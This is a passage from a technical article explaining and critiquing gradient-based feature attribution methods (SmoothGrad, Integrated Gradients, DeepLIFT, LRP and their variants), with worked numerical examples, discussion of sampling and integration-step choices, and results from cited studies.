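The blurred-model identity holds only if the slopes are averaged with their signs. The slope of the fine ripple from the last section swings between −1 and 1. With σ = 0.01, the signed slopes cancel almost perfectly, so the blurred model is nearly flat. But the absolute slopes average about 0.64 and the squared slopes 0.5. For a feature with a steady slope of 0.3, these averages are 0.3 and 0.09, so both rules rank the ripple higher, even though it never moves the output by more than 0.001. Taking the absolute value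 after averaging is harmless by comparison, because it only removes the sign of the blurred model's slope.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. According to Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the original SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe this version, but it was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Anyone who ran that code without changing the default was therefore not using the published formula. In their retraining benchmark, the squared version did much better than the published one. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same name for averaging the signed gradients first and then squaring the result.

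*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Seo and colleagues show that the plain gradient drops out of its formula. This happens because adding the same amount to a feature's slope everywhere doesn't change the variance of that slope. VarGrad therefore measures how much a feature's slope varies near the input, so a feature with a steep but constant slope gets a score of zero, as does every feature in a linear model.

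At (2, 1), these calculations give:

| Score | σ | x1 | x2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 0 | 0.3 | x2 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.159 | 0.3 | x2 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 0.309 | 0.3 | x1 |
| Average of the squares | 1 | 0.159 | 0.09 | x1 |
| Square of the average | 1 | 0.025 | 0.09 | x2 |
| VarGrad | 1 | 0.134 | 0 | x1 |

The slope for x1 is always 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it, but squaring shrinks the slope for x2 from 0.3 to 0.09. This puts x1 first at σ = 1. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, which for x1 is 0.134 + 0.025. The two calculations called SmoothGrad-Squared rank the features in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind any attribution, including the distribution of the perturbations. A report that uses SmoothGrad also needs to give the formula, because the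 name of the variant doesn't identify the calculation.

NoiseGrad multiplies each of the network's weights by random noise centred on 1, then averages the resulting gradients. FusionGrad also adds noise to the input. Zhou, Ma and colleagues treat both methods as the same kind of blurring applied to other variables. But noise in the weights makes the scores depend on how a network stores its function. If one network stores a threshold as 1 and another as 3 − 2, the second threshold varies far more under the noise, even though the two networks compute the same function.

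### When 50 samples are too few

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, show that the error in an average of n attributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. For gradients, their bound on the error also depends on the size of the network's weights, so enough samples for one network may be too few for another.

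A heatmap can stop changing visibly long before the ranking of its features settles. At σ = 2 in the two-feature example, the true scores are 0.309 and 0.3. With 50 samples, the standard error of the score for x1 is about 0.065, and x1 ranks first in only about half of all runs. Reducing the standard error to half the gap between the scores would take nearly 12,000 samples. Few users need to separate two features this close, but an image has thousands of pixels with similar scores, and a list of the top 500 depends on many such comparisons. Some researchers use far fewer than 50 samples, including Hooker and colleagues, who used 15.

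### The SAM study

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much these settings matter in practice. They used two image classifiers from the mid-2010s, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each, which had been taught to classify adversarial examples correctly. They drew 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. On the full validation set, the adversarially trained networks were 51 and 56 percent accurate, and the ordinary ones were 69 and 76 percent accurate.

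They compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of the pixels, the correlation between edge directions, and SSIM, an index of structural similarity. Before any smoothing, the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks showed the outlines of objects. Adding noise to an image also changed these maps much less than it changed those of ordinary networks. The rank correlation between the maps before and after the noise was about 36 times as high.

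In one sweep, they kept σ at 0.15 and compared SmoothGrad maps made with 50 samples to maps made with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The adversarially trained networks' maps were almost identical, while the ordinary networks' maps were less consistent by all three measures. In a second sweep, they compared maps made at σ = 0.2 to maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary networks' maps again changed more. The average rank correlation for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. For the image with the widest gap between the two versions of ResNet, raising σ made the ordinary network's map noisier and the adversarially trained network's map smoother.

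Bansal and colleagues then compared the SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network with the plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. The maps became more alike as the number of samples increased, by all three measures and for both pairs of networks. For ResNet, the SSIM rose to as much as 1.4 times its original value on average. The researchers warn that smoothing could mislead users by making the explanations of two different classifiers look alike. Guided backpropagation also raised the SSIM, from 0.239 to 0.377.

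The resemblance is real, but there is a less worrying explanation that the experiment can't rule out. Adversarial training makes a network's output vary less under small changes to the image, and blurring an ordinary network has a similar effect, so their maps may look alike because the networks rely on some of the same features. The experiment's sweep also starts from the plain gradient, so the first step adds noise to the image, while later steps only reduce the sampling error. Even so, the unsmoothed map is more useful for checking whether a network is fragile, because smoothing hides the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

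Bansal and colleagues also explain why researchers might miss this sensitivity. They scored the accuracy of each heatmap in three ways: how well it located the object, how the class probability changed when they removed the highest-ranked pixels, and how it changed when they inserted those pixels. For each image, they measured how much the scores varied as they changed a setting. For the location score, the typical variation was 51 percent of the mean for ordinary networks and 31 percent for adversarially trained ones. (These figures pool SmoothGrad with three methods that work by altering the image.) Researchers usually report only the average score over a whole dataset, and this average largely hid the variation. If a new setting improves the heatmap for one image and worsens it for another by the same amount, the average stays the same, but anyone relying on either heatmap gets a different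 explanation.

### Choosing how much to blur

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) tie the choice of σ to the user's purpose. They trained two copies of ResNet-50 on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their heatmaps for the same test images. Smoothing with 100 samples and noise at 15 percent of the pixel range raised the average SSIM between the two networks' maps from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between the two lists of 500 highest-ranked pixels, as a share of all pixels on either list, doubled from 0.061 to 0.122. The lists shared about 57 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after it, so most of the pixels on each list still differed. Smoothing also increased this overlap between networks with different designs.

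As σ grows, however, the smoothed map differs more from the network's plain gradient. Ye and Farnia therefore suggest little smoothing for debugging one network's mistake, which requires seeing that network's peculiarities. They suggest more for using networks to learn about the data, where the result shouldn't depend on one training run. This advice is sensible, but agreement between networks doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a method that returned the same map for every network would also produce perfect agreement.

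Other researchers have tried to derive σ from the data or the model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that noise can push a pixel below black or above full brightness, to values that never occur in the network's training inputs. With σ at 20 percent of the pixel range, 12.6 percent of the noisy pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet photographs were out of range, and every photograph had some. Taking more samples can't fix this, because the average that SmoothGrad converges to includes the invalid values.

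Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel value its own noise level:

σ_i = (distance from x_i to the nearer end of the range) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2)).

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, with a recommended value of 0.95. The denominator is then about 2.24, and at most 2.5 percent of a pixel's noisy values are invalid. But a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22 percent of the range, while a pure black or pure white one gets none. AdaptGrad therefore adds little noise to images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are at or near one end of the range, and its results stay close to the plain gradient. Because the noise levels depend on the image, each image also has its own blurred model, which makes scores harder to compare between images.

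*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), which analyses smoothing in terms of frequencies, instead chooses σ by increasing the noise until the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, stops changing. This rule is easy to reproduce and adapts to each model. But by the time the entropy levels off, the noise has changed the network's certainty about as much as it can. Smilkov and colleagues started from images that the network still classified correctly, and their argument for local averaging does not support noise this strong.

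### Averages that blur a moving target

Any choice of σ assumes that the noisy gradients are worth averaging pixel by pixel. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, dispute this for weather forecasting. They explain a forecast for a chosen area, such as rain around Paris, by its gradient with respect to an input, such as high-altitude wind. In one example, noise changed the forecast by only about 1 percent but moved the highlighted areas of the gradient map sideways. Averaging such maps smears one sharp region into a wide, faint one. They attribute the movement partly to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. Noise can change which value is largest, and the gradient then flows back to a different place.

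WassersteinGrad takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1, treating each map as a pile of sand. It then finds the map that takes the least work to reshape into all the noisy maps, where work depends on how much sand moves and how far. On a regional forecasting model, it did better than the standard gradient methods on measures of faithfulness, robustness and sparsity. However, it discards the sign of each score and loses the link to a blurred model. It can also highlight places that no individual gradient did. If one noisy map has a single bright spot at position 10 and another has one at position 14, the ordinary average has two fainter spots at 10 and 14, while WassersteinGrad puts one around 12.

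Another option is to train a network with smoother gradients from the start. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made heatmaps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with a Gaussian filter inside the network. Adversarial training alone made heatmaps sparser and more stable when the image changed slightly, but they could still change when the logits barely moved. Adding the filter improved both kinds of stability, and 65 study participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. However, retraining produces a different network, so its heatmaps can't explain the original network's decisions.

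## Importance as a share of the change from a baseline

In the two-feature example, the plain gradient assigns x1 a score of zero even though x1 contributes to the output, and SmoothGrad assigns it a score that is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute such results to the lack of a comparison. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, which is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of the features. The scores should divide up the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

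Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at their method, Integrated Gradients, through axioms, because every test they could think of left it unclear whether a poor result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. In plain words, the axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
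- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

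The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom in the two-feature example, where x1 scores 0 even though raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output.

### Adding up the slopes

Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and averages the gradient on the way. The score for feature i of a model F is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

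Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. The integral is the average slope for the feature along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes from one end to the other.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = F(b + α(x − b)) be the output after a fraction α of the line. As α grows, every feature moves at once, so

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) · ∂F/∂x_i.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(b). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

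In the two-feature example, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The slope for x1 is 1 until x1 reaches 1, halfway along the line, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5 and x1 changes by 2, so x1 scores 1. The slope for x2 is 0.3 throughout and x2 changes by 1, so x2 scores 0.3. The scores add up to 1.3, and x1 now ranks first.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the original proof of completeness. The proof assumes only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, but a function can meet both conditions and still rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of 0 almost everywhere. They repaired the proof for functions of limited steepness, which include common networks, provided the line from the baseline to the input doesn't run along a kink.

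For max(x1, x2), the whole line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) lies on the kink, where neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns a number, usually by giving a ReLU a slope of 0 when its input is exactly 0. The scores are then (0, 1) if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and (1, 0) if it computes ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Implementation invariance and symmetry both fail here, though such cases should be rare unless two features are exactly tied.

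Sundararajan and colleagues also used their scores to find a fault in a working model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the model's architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### How many steps

A program usually approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m points on the line. With three equal steps in the two-feature example, and the slope measured at the end of each, x1 is 0.667, 1.333 and 2, and its slope is 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 1/3, so x1 scores 0.667 instead of 1. The scores then total 0.967 instead of 1.3. This shortfall of 0.333 is the completeness gap, and it shows that three steps are too few. When m is odd, the gap is 1/m, so reducing it to 1 percent of 1.3 requires 77 steps.

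The rule for placing the points also affects the score. Measuring the slope at the start of each step gives x1 a score of 1.333. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the start and end of each step, gives the exact score of 1, but only because the kink here falls in the middle of a step.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and adding steps if it is too large, but this check can miss errors. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the sum of all the scores, and errors in individual scores can cancel in that sum. For example, the correct scores for min(x1, 1) + ReLU(x2 − 1) at (2, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), are (1, 1). Three right-endpoint steps give (0.667, 1.333), which adds up to exactly 2, so the gap is zero even though both scores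 are wrong by a third.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error that comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of points. A ReLU network's gradient is constant between kinks, so they located every kink on the line and computed the integral exactly. They compared this with the usual approximation, which uses the slope at the start of each step, on three networks that classify small photographs, with a black baseline. Even with enough points for the scores to add up to roughly the right total, the approximate scores had an average relative error of 25 to 45 percent. The trapezoidal rule was much more accurate with fewer points.

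A better check is to repeat the calculation with more steps and compare the individual scores. In the cancelling example, nine steps give (0.889, 1.111), which exposes the error even though the completeness gap is still zero. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather model, reporting both the gap and the correlation between the scores from m steps and from 2m steps. It suggests eight steps for routine use.

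Other models need far more, and published guidance varies:

| Source | Steps |
|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues, most models | 20 to 300, for an error within 5 percent |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, a translation model | 100 to 1,000 |
| Captum, a library for PyTorch models | 50 by default |
| TensorFlow's tutorial | 20 to 300, sometimes thousands |
| Google Cloud | start at 50, with a maximum of 100 |

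Captum's *Integrated Gradients* by default uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule with unequally spaced and weighted points, which Captum describes as the fastest to converge. That speed depends on the gradient changing smoothly, which doesn't happen in a ReLU network. TensorFlow uses the trapezoidal rule. Google Cloud advises users to raise the number of steps until the gap between the scores' sum and the change in the model's output is acceptably small, but its limit of 100 steps may be too low for that. In tests on language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral needed about 500 steps before the gap stopped shrinking noticeably, and it used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

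A small image network can need fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral to divide the change in output among pathways through a network. For 1,012 images of the digit 3, it compared the top-ranked pathways at 64 steps with those at 512, and the lists overlapped by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. This is stronger evidence that 64 steps are enough than a small completeness gap would be, because it concerns the ranking itself.

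Another way to reduce the error is to choose better positions for the sample points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) shows that the error of each step grows roughly with the square of its length and with how fast the gradient changes there. It therefore chooses the points that minimise the total error across steps, which generally means taking shorter steps where the gradient changes quickly.

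### Which path

The straight line is only one way from the baseline to the input. For any path γ(t) that starts at b when t = 0 and ends at x when t = 1, the score for feature i is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt.

Completeness follows by the same derivation as before, so every path gives the same total. Covering the same path at a different speed doesn't change the exact scores, as *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out, so speed can affect only the numerical error. But a different path can change each feature's share of the total.

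Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x1·x2 and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x1 on the horizontal axis, the score for x1 is the area under the path, and the score for x2 is the area above it within the unit square. The two scores therefore always sum to 1. The straight line gives scores of (1/2, 1/2), and the curve x2 = x1² gives (1/3, 2/3).

The disagreement can be larger, as with min(x1, x2), which Sundararajan and colleagues consider at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x2 is three times x1, so the minimum is always x1. The slopes are therefore (1, 0) along the whole line, which gives scores of (1, 0).

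We can also switch the features on one at a time. Raising x1 to 1 while x2 is still 0 leaves the minimum at 0, and then raising x2 to 3 increases it to 1, so x2 gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x1 gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2), the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the gains or costs of a joint project.

At (1, 3), a small change in x2 has no effect, which favours (1, 0), but removing either feature takes the output to 0, which favours an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference seems "somewhat subjective" and give practical reasons for the straight line. The number of orders grows quickly, to more than 3.6 million for ten features, and switching pixels on one at a time creates images that mix the input with the baseline and may look like nothing in the training data. Researchers can estimate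 the average from a sample of orders, but each order still takes one run of the model for every feature.

The choice of path matters only when features interact. In min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2, the slope for each feature depends on that feature alone, so every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives a score of 1 for x1 and 0.3 for x2. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel usually depends on other pixels, so different paths can give different scores.

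### What makes the straight line special

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that Integrated Gradients is uniquely justified. They use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, then argue that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms.

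Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the theorem borrowed from cost sharing doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, serving more demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must allow negative scores, which also admits paths along which a feature's value reverses direction.

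In the x1·x2 example, a path can go once around the edge of the unit square before ending at (1, 1). It raises x1, raises x2, lowers x1, lowers x2, then raises x1 and finally x2 again. The output changes when x2 first rises (+1), when x1 falls (−1) and when x2 rises for the last time (+1). The scores are therefore (−1, 2). They add up to 1 and the method satisfies all four axioms, yet x1 gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

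Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature have a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. This result holds for models with smooth gradients and extends to ReLU networks wherever most of the paths do not run along kinks.

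The argument for the straight line also needed correction. Lerma and Lucas point out that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They constructed such a method, though they see no reason to use it in practice.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, among methods that follow a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, so the path must keep the same shape for every input and baseline.

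Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need a further assumption to rule out averages over paths as well. One of their theorems adds proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For min(x1 + x2, 3) at (1, 3), this gives (0.75, 2.25), the same scores as Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value gives (0.5, 2.5), because x1 adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Proportionality is natural for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for attributions. Another theorem replaces it with symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if one feature's slope is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of distance is at least as large too.

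The corrected theorems are sound, but they justify Integrated Gradients only to someone who accepts these further assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. The theorems also take the baseline as given, so they don't show which one to choose.

### Other paths

Integrated Gradients can produce noisy heatmaps because sharp fluctuations in the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input don't fully average out. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead builds its path step by step, changing the features whose gradients are currently small to avoid regions where the gradient is large. The method preserves symmetry and completeness, but linearity can fail because the path depends on the model, so the path for a sum of two models can differ from the path for either one. The path may also avoid real evidence along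 with the noise.

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur. Lundstrom and colleagues say it is meant to avoid the information that an artificial baseline, such as a black image, would introduce. The user must choose how strongly to blur the starting image. Google Cloud offers a "blur baseline" inspired by this method, but it follows a straight line from the blurred image to the original, so the intermediate images are mixtures of the two rather than progressively sharper versions. The two methods can therefore give different scores even when they start and finish at the same images.

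Some recent methods take their paths from data or from knowledge of the subject. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* uses a path through the genetic profiles of real people, which keeps it close to real data but makes the scores depend on who is in the study. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) follows a path produced by a generative model, so the choice of model affects the scores. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) changes the features according to a graph of which ones cause which. Its scores remain complete in theory, but the user must supply the graph. Estimating how the path changes at each step also adds a numerical error that a straight path doesn't have.

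### Reweighting the steps

Other methods keep the same path but change how they count each step's effect. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the output is changing, because gradients from stretches where the output is flat can add noise to the map. This requires enough points in that part, so the method also spaces its points adaptively.

A step usually has a part at right angles to the gradient. Moving in that direction doesn't change the output, but it raises some scores and lowers others. *IDGI* (2023) removes this effect. If the gradient is (1, 1) and a step moves the features by (0.2, −0.1), the output rises by 0.1 and Integrated Gradients adds (0.2, −0.1) to the scores. IDGI instead divides the 0.1 in proportion to each feature's squared gradient, adding (0.05, 0.05).

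*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) addresses a different fault, which is that tiny changes to an image can drastically alter its heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this can happen to Integrated Gradients in networks with ReLU or max units. In an extreme case, max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, the scores are (1, 0) for the input (1, 0.99) but (0, 1.01) for the input (1, 1.01).

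The entropy-regularised method, ERIG, also divides up the change in output at each step, but feature i receives the fraction

w_i = e^(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j e^(g_j²/τ),

where g_i is the feature's gradient at that point and τ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the fractions nearly equal, and a low one gives almost everything to the feature with the steepest slope. At τ = 3, the scores for max(x1, x2) change only from (0.58, 0.42) to (0.42, 0.59) between the same two inputs.

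This stability has a cost, which becomes visible when the two-feature example gains a third feature that the model ignores. With a zero baseline and an input of (2, 1, 1), the scores are:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| IDGI | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

All four rows add up to 1.3. But because the model is a sum of separate terms, the linearity and dummy axioms require the scores (1, 0.3, 0), and IDGI's scores differ from these. ERIG's do too, and it even gives credit to a feature that has no effect. It does so at every temperature, because e⁰ is 1, so a feature with zero gradient still gets a positive weight. The weights are also never negative, so when the output rises at a step, ERIG can't give a negative share of that rise to a feature that pushed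 the output down.

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on photographs with 200 steps, a black baseline and τ = 3, which they chose by experiment. On six networks, ERIG was on average about 28 percent better than the next-best method at locating the labelled object. On three ranking tests of how well it identified the pixels that the prediction depended on, its average lead over the strongest competitor was only 0.44 percent.

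ERIG's largest gains were in stability, but their size depends on the measure. Under small random changes to the image, the largest absolute change in its heatmap was roughly 30 to 200 times smaller than for the next-best method. On a measure that accounts for the size of the scores, the improvement was between 1.4 and 13 times. ERIG spreads credit thinly over all the pixels, so its scores have less room to change in absolute terms. A method that always gave every pixel the same share would look even more stable.

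In the same tests, Guided Integrated Gradients produced less noisy heatmaps than Integrated Gradients on all six networks, by both of the study's noise measures. But removing the pixels it ranked highest reduced every network's confidence less than removing those Integrated Gradients ranked highest, so reducing noise evidently doesn't always improve the ranking.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

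DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds. It runs the model on both inputs and records the value entering each unit, z for the input and z̄ for the baseline. On the backward pass, it replaces the slope of a unit φ with the ratio

(φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄).

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's standard "rescale" rule amounts to a modified gradient calculation. Backpropagation uses each nonlinear unit's average slope between its baseline input and its actual input, instead of its slope at the actual input. Multiplying the result for each feature by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives the score.

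In the two-feature example, the network computes min(x1, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1). The ReLU receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input, so its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, and the score for x1 is 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives (1, 0.3), the same as Integrated Gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the heatmap of the horse and the watermark, distributes the model's output backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share to the units below in proportion to their contributions. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator of this proportion to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that, apart from the effect of ε, this version is equivalent to computing the gradient with each unit's slope replaced by φ(z)/z and multiplying it by the input.

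For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input, and it gives x1 a score of 0 in the two-feature example. If the network also has no constant terms, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same result. Integrated Gradients does so because multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero. Most networks have constant terms, and the methods can then disagree.

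Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with units such as the sigmoid, or logistic function. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so for an input of 0.01 the ratio φ(z)/z is about 50.

Replacing slopes with ratios can also make the scores depend on a network's wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

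- f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both f and g output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, which uses the ratio of each ReLU's change in output to its change in input, gives the same scores for f but (2, −1) for g. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The input to g's inner ReLU on x1 goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The scores for g are therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

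Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for finite differences. The ratios do multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel. The rule fails when several features feed into one unit, because a single ratio then has to represent the effect of all of them, and its value depends on where the network applies its ReLUs.

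They report that layer-wise relevance propagation also gives different scores for f and g, but this depends on the version. If each unit divides its whole share among the features, with none for the constant −1, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If the constant receives part of the share, as in the version Ancona and colleagues analyse, the method reduces to gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both. These scores don't depend on the wiring, but they add up to 2 when the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey include such conservation rules, along with the path and the baseline, among the choices a study should report.

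Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to Integrated Gradients, especially for simple models, but it failed on LSTMs, which multiply the outputs of some units together. For example, the output of ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) rises from 0 to 2 when the input moves from a zero baseline to (3, 1). Using ratios for the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative for the product gives scores of (2, 2), which add up to twice the actual change, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.33, 0.67).

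## The case that no single setting is correct

At the input (2, 1), the function min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 gets scores of (0, 0.3) from the plain gradient, (0.159, 0.3) from SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1, and (1, 0.3) from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Pluralists regard all three as correct answers to different questions. The plain gradient gives the slope at the input, SmoothGrad gives the average slope nearby, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature's share of the change in output from the baseline to the input. On this view, people should expect the scores to differ, and anyone who publishes one should state the question it answers.

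Changing a setting within one method can change the question too. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey point out that moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the scores to (0, 1), because the baseline then differs from the input only in x2. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns detecting floods in radar images, likewise argues that different baselines can serve different scientific questions.

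Some choices can still be wrong. The number of integration steps or noisy samples only controls how closely a program approximates a score that the other settings define, so too few steps give a wrong answer. A proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself suggests that the formula itself can also be faulty.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

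Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Four compare the k highest-scoring features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the fraction of these features that the explanations share, and rank agreement is the fraction they share in the same position. The other two of these four count shared features with the same sign, or with the same sign and position. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the fraction of pairs in the same order. Suppose one method ranks income first, debt second and age third, while another ranks debt first, income second and age third. The two share all three top features, but only age has the same position, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so the pairwise score is 2/3.

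They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and two methods that need only the model's outputs, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features, news articles, and photographs. For the tabular data, they used 1,500 steps for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 samples for SmoothGrad after checking that more would barely change the scores, so poor approximation can't explain the disagreement.

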